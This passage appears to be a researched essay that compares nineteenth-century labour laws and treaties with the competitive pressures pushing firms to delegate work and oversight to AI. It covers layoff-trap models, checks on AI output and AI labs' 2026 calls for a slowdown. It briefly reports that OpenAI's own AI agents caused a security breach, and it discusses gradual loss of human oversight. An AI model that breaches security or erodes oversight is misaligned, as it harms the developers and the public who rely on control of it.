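Five of the nine justices voted to strike the Act down. Earlier bans had covered goods such as lottery tickets and impure food, which did harm after they arrived, whereas cloth made by children was harmless in itself. Justice Day wrote for the majority that Congress had no general authority to equalise economic conditions between states. Each state could still protect its own children, but it had to accept any business it lost by doing so.

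Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, dissenting, thought it absurd to hold that a ban was "permissible as against strong drink but not as against the product of ruined lives". His shrewder argument about competition was that the states, had they been independent countries, could each have shut out their neighbours' goods. The Constitution had transferred that power from the states to Congress, so if Congress could not use it, nobody could.

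Congress next tried a 10% tax on the profits of firms that employed children, but the Court struck that down too, in 1922. Congress succeeded only with the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which restricted child labour and set minimum wages and maximum hours for adults. In its first year, the Act required employers to pay at least 25 cents an hour, and extra after 44 hours a week, to anyone making goods for sale across state lines. Congress declared in the Act that poor labour conditions were an unfair method of competition.

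Prosecutors charged a Georgia lumber manufacturer with breaking these rules. His lawyers objected that the Act let Congress "impose the standard of living of one section of the country upon another". The objection had merit, because cheap labour may be the main thing a poor region can offer a new factory, and a national minimum reduces that advantage. Northern firms could gain from such a law for the same reason Marvel thinks large steam mills gained from the Act of 1833.

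In *United States v. Darby* (1941), 67 years after the Massachusetts ten-hour law, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Act and overruled its 1918 decision. Congress could now bar goods from interstate trade because of how a firm had treated the people who made them, and it could also regulate the work itself. This gave the federal government roughly the power Parliament had held since 1802 to bind every competitor in the national market at once.

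How far competition had held the states back is less clear. The account of repealed and postponed laws comes from lawyers who needed to show that the states could not manage alone. Yet by 1918 every state had some limit on child labour, according to a brief that Justice Day cited. North Carolina's minimum age was 12, while Congress wanted 14 for factories. Competition evidently had not prevented child-labour laws, though it may have kept them weak.

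### Early attempts at international agreement

Countries had no common legislature, so reformers had to persuade each government separately. Owen appealed to the European powers when their representatives met at Aix-la-Chapelle in 1818. From the 1840s Daniel Legrand, a manufacturer in Alsace, repeatedly sent governments memoranda in favour of common labour laws. His early proposals covered children and girls but mostly left out adult women, according to *Studies and Reports*, a publication of the International Labour Office.

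Governments first jointly considered protections for women workers at a conference in Berlin in 1890. The delegates voted that women should not work underground in mines, at night in industry or for more than eleven hours a day, but these resolutions were not binding.

Binding treaties followed at Bern on 26 September 1906, including one that prohibited night work for women in industry. The UK Treaty Series' *International Convention respecting the Prohibition of Night Work for Women* (1910) records that Britain ratified it within a year. The Factory Acts already kept women out of British mills at night, so the treaty required much more change from Britain's rivals than from Britain. It did not come into force until January 1912.

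The other treaty banned white phosphorus, also called yellow phosphorus, from matches. This one would have changed how British factories made matches, and Britain refused to sign it.

### Why the ban on white phosphorus worked

White phosphorus made matches that would strike on any surface. It also gave some of the people who made them "phossy jaw", a disease in which the jawbone died. Safety matches, which strike only on the box, did not need white phosphorus.

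In 1900 the British government chose strict factory rules instead of a ban. A minister told the Lords in April 1907 that match workers had suffered five cases of the disease in the first five years of the rules, two of them fatal (Hansard, 1907). Another man had died that January, but he had worked in an Irish match factory for twelve years before the rules existed, and the minister thought he had caught the disease there.

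Lord Lytton, who wanted a ban, replied in effect that Britain was using an impossible condition as an excuse. Britain had offered to join the treaty only if every country that exported these matches also joined. One of those countries was the United States, and everyone involved knew that its federal government lacked the power to make such a promise on behalf of the states.

Foreign competition gave the British government some excuse for not banning white phosphorus matches. In March 1908 the home secretary, Herbert Gladstone, confirmed that Norway and Sweden had banned their sale at home but still let factories make them for export. He did not think British manufacturers were ready to give up white phosphorus.

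By December 1908, all the British match makers had told the Home Office that they would accept a ban on white phosphorus if it also covered imports. Britain had imported about 10 million gross of boxes of matches in 1907 (Hansard, 1908). Six million gross were safety matches, and most of the rest, roughly half a billion boxes, probably contained white phosphorus. Parliament passed the ban, and on 28 December 1908 Britain joined the treaty it had refused to sign two years earlier.

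The American obstacle remained, but the import ban made it much less important. Article 1 of the treaty, printed in the UK Treaty Series' *Accession of the United Kingdom to the International Convention Signed at Berne* (1909), required each member to prohibit the manufacture, importation and sale of white phosphorus matches. British firms no longer had to worry that a Swedish firm would undersell them in Leeds with matches they were not allowed to make. They could still lose customers in countries outside the treaty, but each country that joined closed another market to firms that still used white phosphorus.

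The firms also had substitutes to sell. Bryant and May, one of the best-known British makers, was already producing every kind of match the public wanted without white phosphorus. Patents covered some of the substitutes, so a ban might have left the trade to two or three companies. Gladstone told the Commons, in Hansard's *White phosphorus matches prohibition bill*, that the patent holders had agreed to license their methods to other firms at a nominal price. The Act let the government enforce reasonable terms.

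Lord Ronaldshay still suspected a manufacturers' trust and higher prices. He pointed out that all five cases in the previous five years came from one of the ten factories using white phosphorus, which suggested bad management there. Gladstone answered that the other factories had stayed safe only through constant watchfulness. A ban would end the danger without requiring inspectors to check ventilation or workers' teeth.

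American match makers faced almost exactly the problem that would defeat the Keating-Owen Act. Moss (1994) found in *Kindling a Flame under Federalism* that nearly all interested parties supported abolishing white phosphorus matches, but no state wanted to act first for fear of driving the industry away. In 1908 the reformer John Andrews had found more than 150 cases of phossy jaw connected with factories that doctors thought were free of it. Diamond Match held the American patent on a safe substitute, phosphorus sesquisulfide. President Taft asked the company to give up the patent, and according to Appalachian History's *The pitiful victims live in a protracted hell* (2017), it did so in January 1911.

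Reformers and business leaders then got round the limits on federal power with a tax. The U.S. Congress' *An Act To provide for a tax upon white phosphorus matches* (1912) charged manufacturers two cents per hundred matches, which priced white phosphorus matches out of the market. It also banned imports from 1913 and exports from 1914, and required foreign governments to certify that matches shipped to the United States contained no white phosphorus. The Supreme Court rejected a tax on child labour in 1922, but almost nobody in the match trade had a reason to fight the match tax in 1912.

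The certificate could be checked because a chemist can find white phosphorus in a match. The hours laws had no such test, since cloth does not show how long the weaver worked or how old she was. In *Hammer v. Dagenhart*, the mill's side emphasised that goods made by children were no different from any others. A country that wanted to keep out cloth made in a fourteen-hour day would have had to send inspectors to foreign mills or trust foreign inspectors. A ban on insurance decisions made by AI would have the same problem, since a letter refusing a claim need not reveal whether a person or an AI made the decision.

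Even with these advantages, the match treaty spread slowly. Ten countries had ratified it by the First World War, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Phosphorus in Matches* (1924). Another 13, including India, Japan and China, joined after the new International Labour Organization recommended it in 1919. Argentina and Chile did not join until 1936.

The preamble to the organisation's constitution, also from 1919, used the old objection about foreign competition as an argument for common rules. It said that any nation's failure to adopt humane conditions of labour was an obstacle to others that wanted to improve their own. But agreeing with this did not commit governments to common rules, and Britain never ratified the organisation's first convention, which set an eight-hour day and a 48-hour week in industry.

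### Did trade spread labour laws or undercut them?

Huberman and Meissner (2010), in *Riding the Wave of Trade*, found that trade helped spread labour regulation from country to country before 1914. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if foreign competition were the main influence on labour law, because countries that traded heavily should then have been the most reluctant to regulate.

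Their method, directed dyad-year event history analysis, treats each ordered pair of countries in each year as a separate observation. Belgium paired with Germany in 1890 is one observation, and Germany paired with Belgium is another, because either might copy the other. The researchers can then estimate whether a country was more likely to adopt its partner's labour laws when the two traded more. As an invented example, suppose countries copied a partner's law in 6 of every 100 pair-years with heavy trade and 3 of every 100 with light trade. Copying would then be twice as likely with heavy trade, though other differences between the pairs might explain some of the gap.

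Huberman and Meissner conclude that access to markets was an important way to encourage other countries to regulate. They also find that the kind of trade mattered as much as the amount. The industrial countries of Europe sold one another different varieties of the same goods, and they tended to copy their partners' laws. New World countries exported less differentiated products and faced little pressure to copy other countries' laws.

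One plausible reason is that a maker of distinctive cloth, unlike a seller of ordinary wheat, can raise his price slightly without losing all his customers. European manufacturers also had rivals in the countries they sold to, who had a motive to demand that imports meet the same rules. A country that imported wheat to feed its factory workers had much less reason to reject it over farmhands' hours.

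The result needs some caution because European countries that traded heavily were often neighbours. Their reformers and trade unionists read the same pamphlets and attended the same congresses, so some laws might have spread without any pressure from trade. The date of a law is also a poor guide to its effect. Britain's Act of 1802, for example, was largely unenforced.

The European pattern is still compatible with what happened in America. A European government could threaten to tax or exclude a neighbour's goods, so a country with lax laws risked losing customers. Massachusetts traded even more freely with the Carolinas, and its mills had to compete with southern ones, but its legislature could not make the same threat. By 1941 the federal government's lawyers were arguing before the Supreme Court that the Constitution stopped a state from refusing goods made under poor conditions.

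## How competition pushes firms to delegate work and decisions to AI

A firm that wants to keep people making its decisions may face much the same pressure as a mill owner who wanted to stop his engine early. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI systems to become better and faster than managers at choosing investments, organising supplies and predicting markets. Companies that kept strict human oversight would then fall behind those that gave it up, and some might be unable to compete at all.

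The concern extends beyond jobs to human influence in general. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. Businesses have to care what people want because they need workers and customers. If AI does most of the work, most people lose their wages and much of their power as customers. Strikes achieve little when AI can do the strikers' jobs, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to voters. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as each firm tries to keep up with its rivals.

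The law may add to the pressure. Employers of people must deal with minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems face few equivalent costs. In an invented example, a clerk costs £80 a day in pay plus £20 in payroll taxes and compliance. The employer would save money by using an AI system that costs £90, even though the clerk would be cheaper without the extra £20. Some of the rules that make the clerk more expensive descend from the Factory Acts.

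Firms and workers may also stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, so fewer people have the skill when a firm chooses between a person and AI. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, but training a human expert takes years.

This is an argument from incentives. Kulveit and colleagues don't measure how much business a firm loses by keeping people in charge, or show that firms would be better off if they all held back. The mill owners faced a dilemma only if shorter hours made them better off as a group. If firms as a group gain by replacing people, competition only speeds up a change they would have chosen anyway.

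### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that firms might lose as a group because workers are also customers, so a firm that lays people off reduces its rivals' sales as well as its own.

In their model, *N* identical firms each have the same number of positions. Each firm chooses what fraction of them, α, to hand to AI. Four quantities matter most:

- *w* is the yearly wage for one position, and *c* is what AI costs to do the same work. The saving is *s* = *w* − *c*.
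- λ is the share of their income that workers spend on what these firms sell.
- η is the share of a displaced worker's lost income that new jobs or benefits replace.
- *k* measures how quickly AI gets harder to integrate as a firm automates more. The cost of integration is *k*α²/2 per position.

A displaced worker loses (1 − η)*w* of income and would have spent a fraction λ of it on the firms' goods. Each layoff therefore costs the firms ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w* in sales. Since the *N* firms share the market equally, the firm that made the layoff loses only ℓ/*N*.

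A firm that automates slightly more gains *s* but loses ℓ/*N* in its own sales and *k*α to the extra difficulty. It stops when the gain equals the losses, at *s* − ℓ/*N* − *k*α = 0, so the competitive rate is α = (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*. If all the firms chose one rate together to maximise their total profit, they would count the whole of ℓ and stop at (*s* − ℓ)/*k*. Both formulas assume that the rate is between 0 and 1.

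With ten firms, *w* = 1, *c* = 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3 and *k* = 1, the saving *s* is 0.7 and the lost demand ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35. Competing firms automate 0.7 − 0.35/10 = 0.665 of their positions. If they decided together, they would automate 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35 of them.

The next table shows what this means for a firm with 1,000 positions. It gives the change in yearly profit, measured in workers' wages, compared with a trade in which nobody automates.

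| This firm automates | The other nine automate 35% | The other nine automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 61 | −38 |
| 66.5% | 111 | 12 |

The firm earns about 50 wages more by automating 66.5%, whatever the other firms do. But when all ten firms do so, each gains only 12 wages, compared with 61 if they all keep to the lower rate. The four results fall in the same order as the payoffs *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* in Ertürk's model of the mills. Workers' total income, including the income replaced by new jobs and benefits, falls by about 25% at the lower rate and 47% at the higher one.

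More competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would bear all the lost sales and stop at 35%, two firms would each go to 52.5%, and a very large number of firms would each approach 70%.

Voluntary agreements between firms are of limited help. If five of the ten firms agreed to maximise their joint profit, they would automate 52.5% of their positions, while the others would stay at 66.5%. Each member would gain the equivalent of 21 wages and each outsider 36, so every firm would prefer to let others make the agreement. The 26 Staffordshire potteries that petitioned for a law in 1863 had given up on voluntary agreements.

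### A tax or a cap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a Pigouvian tax, which charges whoever causes a harm for the part that falls on others. Here the tax on each automated position is ℓ(1 − 1/*N*), or 0.315 of a year's wage, and it lowers the competitive rate to exactly 35%.

In the model, most other remedies don't affect the layoff decisions that cause the problem. A universal basic income raises every firm's sales by the same amount however many people it lays off, and a tax on profits takes the same share, so neither changes how many layoffs are most profitable for the firm. Retraining helps because it raises η, and giving workers shares in the firm helps because they spend some of the profits. But under realistic conditions, neither worker shares nor bargaining between firms and workers closes the whole gap.

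Their equations imply that a uniform cap would work equally well here, though a cap is not among the policies they compare. If the law barred firms from automating more than 35% of their positions, every firm would automate exactly 35%, because further layoffs would still be profitable at that point. Parliament took the same approach in the Factory Acts, setting maximum hours for young people in every mill in the trade rather than taxing the eleventh hour of their work.

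Firms would probably prefer the cap to the tax. At 35% automation, the tax would cost a firm with 1,000 positions about 110 workers' wages a year, more than the 61 it gains when it and its rivals all automate less. Unless the government returned the money, the firm would be worse off than under unrestrained competition.

The two policies also age differently. If AI's cost fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the best common rate would rise to 55%. The tax would produce that rate without any adjustment, while Parliament would have to revise the cap. But AI may also let a firm produce more from each position and take customers from its rivals. Since every firm does this, the gains cancel out and the best common rate stays at 35%, but the temptation to automate grows. The cap would then still be right and the tax would have to go up. (This counts only the firms' profits. Customers would gain from the lower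 prices.)

The tax is much milder than the one some members of Parliament wanted to put on power looms, since it takes less than half of the 0.7 that AI saves. But it would be harder to collect. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that AI, unlike a physical machine, is intangible, mobile and spread across many services.

### Lost customers, unequal firms and new work

The example assumes that workers spend half of their income on what these ten firms sell. That may be reasonable for a large part of the economy, but not for a single industry. If workers spend 3% of their income on insurance, ℓ is only 0.021. Competing insurers would then automate 69.8% of their positions and cooperating insurers 67.9%, so insurers would gain almost nothing by limiting automation together.

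Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas regard their single-sector model as cautious because layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others. They are right about the total loss, but most of it falls on firms outside the industry, so limiting AI use by insurers alone would mainly benefit businesses in other industries. Parliament could start with textiles because a shorter working day there tended to raise the price of yarn, which let the mills recover some of the cost. If lost demand is the reason for limiting AI, the case for doing so one industry at a time is much weaker.

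Governments might also replace the lost demand by other means. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models a whole economy in which automation moves income from workers, who spend most of it, to owners, who save more. If policymakers do not respond, firms that automate to raise their profits can end up with lower ones, as in the layoff trap. But if the central bank cuts interest rates enough to keep everyone in work, the same technology produces a boom, and after some years workers consume more than before.

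This is difficult because automation raises inflation at first, and interest rates may later have to fall below zero. Fornaro and Wolf therefore also suggest employment subsidies or cuts in labour taxes, which would narrow the cost difference between the £80 clerk and the £90 AI system. They do not predict a slump, and if policy can keep customers spending, firms no longer share a financial reason for restraint.

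The model also leaves out differences between firms. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) finds that public companies that had spent more per employee on research, software and administration were more likely to adopt OpenAI's business product. The ECB (2026), the euro area's central bank, also finds more AI adoption among large, young, listed and venture-backed firms.

Suppose half of the ten firms can integrate AI twice as easily as the rest, so their *k* is 0.5. The most profitable arrangement for the group is now 70% automation for these firms and 35% for the others. A single tax rate produces both levels, which a single cap cannot do. A cap at 35%, for example, holds back the firms that are best at using AI, much as a uniform twelve-hour limit held back river mills that needed longer days after a drought.

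New work could remove the trap. If displaced workers soon found jobs that paid as well as their old ones, η would be 1, ℓ would be zero, and competing firms would automate at the best common rate. If the new jobs paid better, firms would automate too little. In a German experiment, *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), employers expected new tasks in legal technology, compliance and working with AI. But Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. Even partial losses would be enough to keep firms in the trap. At η = 0.8, the ten firms would automate 69% of their positions when 60% would be best for them.

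### Who checks the AI's work

Layoffs change who does the work, but a firm can also keep all its staff and stop checking what its AI systems produce. Stopping those checks is closer to the loss of oversight that concerns Kulveit and colleagues.

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models how people use experience to decide whether to verify an AI system's output. They check more carefully for a while after catching a serious error, but come to trust the output if it is usually good enough. Each person's habit can be sensible, but Hila argues that without shared standards these habits create a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone has to rely on less trustworthy information.

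Suppose ten consultancies use one another's published market figures. Checking a report costs £1,000, and leaving it unchecked causes errors that cost the ten firms £3,000 in total, shared equally. A consultancy that skips the check saves £1,000 and bears £300 of the damage. All ten skip it, although each check would have saved the group £2,000. (The example is invented. Hila's model is about individual users and does not cover firms' layoffs.)

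Hila is more hopeful than Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas about escaping this competitive pressure without a tax. People who deal with each other repeatedly can reward those who check AI's work and avoid those who don't, and professions and institutions can set norms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that this would work for layoffs, because firms can't see how far their rivals have automated, and punishing a rival afterwards would not undo its large and mostly irreversible investment. Checking may be easier to sustain where clients can tell whether it was done, for instance because a named person signs the report.

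In early 2025, at least, most British businesses that used AI said people were still checking its work. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Adoption Research* (2026) draws on interviews with 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025. Among those using AI, 84% reported at least some human input or checking, 67% reported a significant amount, and 2% reported none.

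The answers came from the person responsible for technology in each firm, so they miss staff who used AI without telling anyone. They may also describe an early stage of AI use. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Bastani and Cachon, who find that effective human oversight becomes prohibitively expensive to encourage as AI gets more reliable. If a reviewer finds one mistake in a thousand decisions, an employer can't easily tell whether the reviewer is checking carefully or not at all, and a rival that drops the reviewer will look just as accurate for a long time.

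### How far firms have gone

Surveys give very different figures for AI use, mostly because their questions differ. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026), which covers a study by European Central Bank economists, reports that about 70% of euro area firms reported some use in 2025, but only 7% called it significant. The American figures are also hard to compare over time, because in November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about its use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

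Few American firms using AI had handed over much work to it. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 66% of these firms used AI only to help people with their tasks. Of the firms that had used AI to replace tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. But firms using AI tend to be larger than other firms. In the winter of 2025–26, they accounted for 18% of businesses and 32% of employment, according to the working-paper version of the paper.

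Some companies say AI has let them cut thousands of jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Salesforce, which sells business software, replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI agents. Such statements don't prove that AI caused the layoffs, because employers may prefer to attribute them to AI rather than to weak sales.

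In the euro area survey, firms using AI expected to employ more people, and the economists found no evidence of job losses. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement so far has been too small to test their theory. Falling profits across an industry during large layoffs would support the theory, because a cheaper way of working would normally raise profits.

### Do firms adopt AI because their rivals do?

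Firms in the same industry often adopt a technology at the same time. They may be reacting to each other, or they may have the same reasons to adopt it. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, in *Innovation without borders?*, separated these explanations with an experiment on 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries in late 2025. They asked each firm to guess how many similar firms had invested in AI, at home and in Germany, France and Italy. Most firms guessed too low. The researchers then told a random half of the firms the true figures.

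The firms that received the figures planned to put 10.13% of their investment over the next year into AI, compared with 8.33% for the others. The researchers could separate the effect of domestic rivals from that of foreign ones because a firm that had guessed right about one group learned something new only about the other. For every extra percentage point of domestic rivals that a firm expected to invest in AI, it raised the planned AI share of its own investment by 0.57 percentage points. Expectations about foreign rivals had no statistically significant effect.

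The last result is relevant to the old objection that foreign competition makes national limits futile. If firms mostly watch their domestic rivals, a national law could remove much of the pressure on them. But European firms in the experiment were asked about other European firms, which they may not have seen as close competitors. A manufacturer that sells mainly abroad could react quite differently.

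Firms may respond to news that similar firms are investing in AI because they fear falling behind, or because they take the news as a sign that AI works. Baumann and colleagues found a stronger response in markets with more competition, which points to fear, but they describe this evidence as suggestive.

An earlier experiment in Italy had a different result. Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, gave half of about 3,000 firms accurate figures on their competitors' use of AI and robots. The figures made firms more likely to plan to use robots but had no significant effect on their plans for AI, though the researchers could not rule out a modest one. They suggest this was because many firms had already adopted AI or were still experimenting cautiously. The effect on plans for robots was, if anything, slightly larger in less competitive markets, suggesting that firms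 were also learning from one another.

Both experiments measured plans, whereas *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025) followed German firms for a year after giving some of them information about AI's productivity gains and its adoption in their industry. Where the person answering had real authority over decisions, the firm was more likely to have adopted AI a year later. Firms that already used AI cut their prices when they learned about competitors' adoption. These price cuts are fairly direct evidence of competitive pressure and suggest that customers receive some of the savings.

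These findings support Kulveit and colleagues more than they support the layoff trap model. In the basic version of that model, a firm's best rate of automation is 66.5% whatever its rivals do, so news about rivals should not change how much it automates. The firm's automation can reduce its rivals' sales even if it ignores them.

### Does holding back cost money?

So far, most firms seem to lose little by holding back from AI. In the British survey, 77% of businesses using AI had seen no change in revenue, and 12% had seen an increase. The euro area study found no overall difference in productivity between users and non-users, although users in technology industries were more likely to report higher productivity.

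For some firms the cost may be larger. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that, among the largest American companies, those that integrate AI deeply see their profitability dip before it rises, in a "J-curve". A company that compared itself with such a rival during the dip would wrongly conclude that it could safely wait.

All these studies describe earlier and weaker systems than firms can buy now. Kulveit and colleagues' forecast is about AI that outperforms people at most mental work. Most firms could do without AI in 2025, but this is weak evidence of whether they could do without such a system.

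### Could restraint pay for itself?

Some mills made up much of the output they lost when they shortened the working day. At Robert Gardner's mill in Preston, weavers produced about 11% more an hour.

In the layoff example, a firm that automates 35% of its jobs while its rivals automate 66.5% loses the equivalent of about 50 workers' wages a year. It still employs 650 people, so it would break even if automating less made each of them about 8% more productive. That seems achievable, judging by Gardner's mill. But if AI became twice as easy to integrate, the rivals would automate every job, and the restrained firm's workers would have to produce about 33% more for it to break even.

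It's also less clear where the improvement would come from. Rohde (2026) argues in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* that firms which replace people save money now but face costs later, because somebody has to check the AI's output and the firms lose staff who understand their systems and could train beginners. He cites a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools on their own large projects but believed they had been faster. The slowdown itself is weak evidence about current tools, which have improved a lot since then. The programmers' mistake is still relevant, because mill owners had also misjudged what the last hour of the working day was worth.

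Rohde's essay reviews other people's research and does not measure the later costs. Even if he is right, a firm would wait much longer for its reward than Gardner did, whose bookkeeper could see the results within ten weeks. A company that trains junior staff for five years may also lose them to a competitor that trained nobody. Marx thought mill owners overworked their workers for a similar reason.

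The people who would gain most from restraint are therefore probably workers and, if Kulveit and colleagues are right, the public, whose influence depends on businesses and governments needing them. Customers would give up some cheaper and faster services. Firms would gain as a group only if layoffs reduced their sales, and even then only up to a point. If AI cost almost nothing and were twice as easy to integrate as in the example, the ten firms would automate every position even if they decided together, so a cap designed to protect their profits would allow them to replace everyone.

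## Whether a coalition for limits on AI delegation could form

The members of the ten-hours coalition disagreed about most things but could all support a ten-hour limit on the working day. By late 2026 several groups in the United States wanted limits on AI, but they had no common demand. Most of them wanted to slow the development of stronger systems, which would leave firms free to delegate work to the systems they already had.

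### The developers' petition

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list of signatories made that day contains 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026). The signatories included 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta.

In an open letter, employees of frontier AI labs wrote that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, after which progress could outrun anyone's ability to control the results. The letter, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic then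 endorsed the letter as companies.

The Staffordshire pottery firms had reasoned in the same way in 1863, but they wanted a law at once. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of the AI signatories, said they did not want a pause, only the ability to have one later (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They give up little by asking for tools that nobody may ever use. A real slowdown could cost them a lot of money, since the staff of OpenAI and Anthropic include many soon-to-be billionaires, according to Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief*.

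The potters were also asking for limits on their own workshops. A law on AI delegation would mainly bind the insurers, banks, hospitals and public offices that use AI. The companies that build it are more like the engineers who sold machinery to the mills. A developer that wants to slow the race for stronger models could still lose sales if the law stopped customers from using the current ones. The equivalent of the potters' petition would be a group of insurers asking for a law that requires every insurer to keep people in charge of claims.

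About one pottery in seven signed in 1863. By the evening of 28 July, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to a rough count that Mowshowitz reprints. Senior people were much more likely to sign, and those who did included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

### A six-week delay and a proposal for shared limits

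The most capable models cost a great deal to train, and a developer earns much of that back in the first few months after release. Then rivals catch up and profit margins shrink, so every week of delay is expensive, as a post by Willison (2026) explains. Suppose a model sells well for 26 weeks, until a rival releases a better one. If the developer releases it six weeks late and the rival keeps to schedule, the model has only 20 good weeks and earns 23% less. If both companies are six weeks late, it still gets its 26 weeks. (These figures are invented.)

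Anthropic nevertheless delayed its next model on its own. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first major stage of building the model, by at least six weeks. The reasons he gave, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), were to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it behaves as its developers intend. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. He also announced a trial rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

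OpenAI had also paused training that summer after a security breach by its own AI agents, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The leading developers can evidently exercise some restraint alone, as Robert Owen could at New Lanark. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks a slowdown would probably need an international agreement.

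On the day of Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI asked developers to agree on limits (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Under their proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, developers would accept "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed human capabilities, and would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point, because a developer can keep raising a limit that has no number attached. The ten-hours movement, by contrast, demanded a specific limit on daily working hours.

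A voluntary agreement might be easier to reach than it was in the potteries, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. But competitors who agree to hold back production may be breaking competition law. One OpenAI employee who signed the July statement mentioned this problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) likewise expects some useful kinds of coordination will need the government's help to be legal.

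### Whether the leading companies would profit from the rules

Marvel thought that large steam mills backed the Act of 1833 because it hurt their smaller rivals. Critics make a similar charge against the AI companies that ask for regulation, and Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of it. Some rules would certainly favour big firms. If the law required an audit that cost $20 million a year, a company with sales of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its income on it, while one with sales of $100 million would spend 20%. (Again, the figures are invented.)

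A slowdown for everybody would also tend to keep the leading companies ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Nearly half of the first day's signatories worked there. Willison reports that Anthropic has also called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the output of a stronger one. A crackdown would protect Anthropic's sales whether or not it improved safety.

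Some of Amodei's other positions fit the charge less well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should generally be free to pass stricter laws than Congress, and that a company should remain liable for careless harm even if it obeyed the safety rules. A company that wanted regulation mainly as protection would probably prefer one mild national law and immunity from lawsuits.

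What the AI companies leave out of their proposals may matter more than their motives. William Kenworthy and Robert Gardner had commercial reasons for wanting a ten-hour law, but their evidence was still useful because it concerned the working hours the law would limit. Amodei's five principles for legislation cover risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the general pace of development. A developer could follow all five and still sell an insurer a system that decides every claim, because none of them limits what customers delegate to AI.

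### Workers who can stop the work

AI researchers now have some of the power that skilled spinners had. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies become much more interested in a practice after a few recruits have named it. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to please Anthropic, though he thinks the effect is usually good.

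Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July statement, resigned from Anthropic in September and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. An employer has to give some weight to the views of staff it cannot easily replace. But Anthropic disclosed in June that its AI, Claude, was writing more than 80% of its code, so these workers could lose their bargaining power sooner than most.

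Unions come closer than developers to asking for limits on delegation, because they are concerned with what employers do with AI. Ζαφειροπούλου (2026), in *ΗΠΑ*, reported in November that American unions were demanding formal safeguards and protection for jobs.

Film and television writers have already won limits on delegation to AI. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023, and the resulting contract bars studios from treating AI output as a writer's work or requiring writers to use AI. It covers all the major studios, so none of them can undercut the others by ignoring it. A contract can serve some of the same purpose as a Factory Act in an industry where one union bargains with all the main employers.

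The writers succeeded when AI could not replace them. Studios in 2023 needed writers to make a new series, just as mills had needed piecers to spin. Once AI can do the strikers' jobs, a strike may only give the employer a reason to switch to AI. Mill owners facing a spinners' strike in the 1820s asked the engineer Richard Roberts for a spinning mule that needed less skill to operate, and he patented his self-acting mule in 1825.

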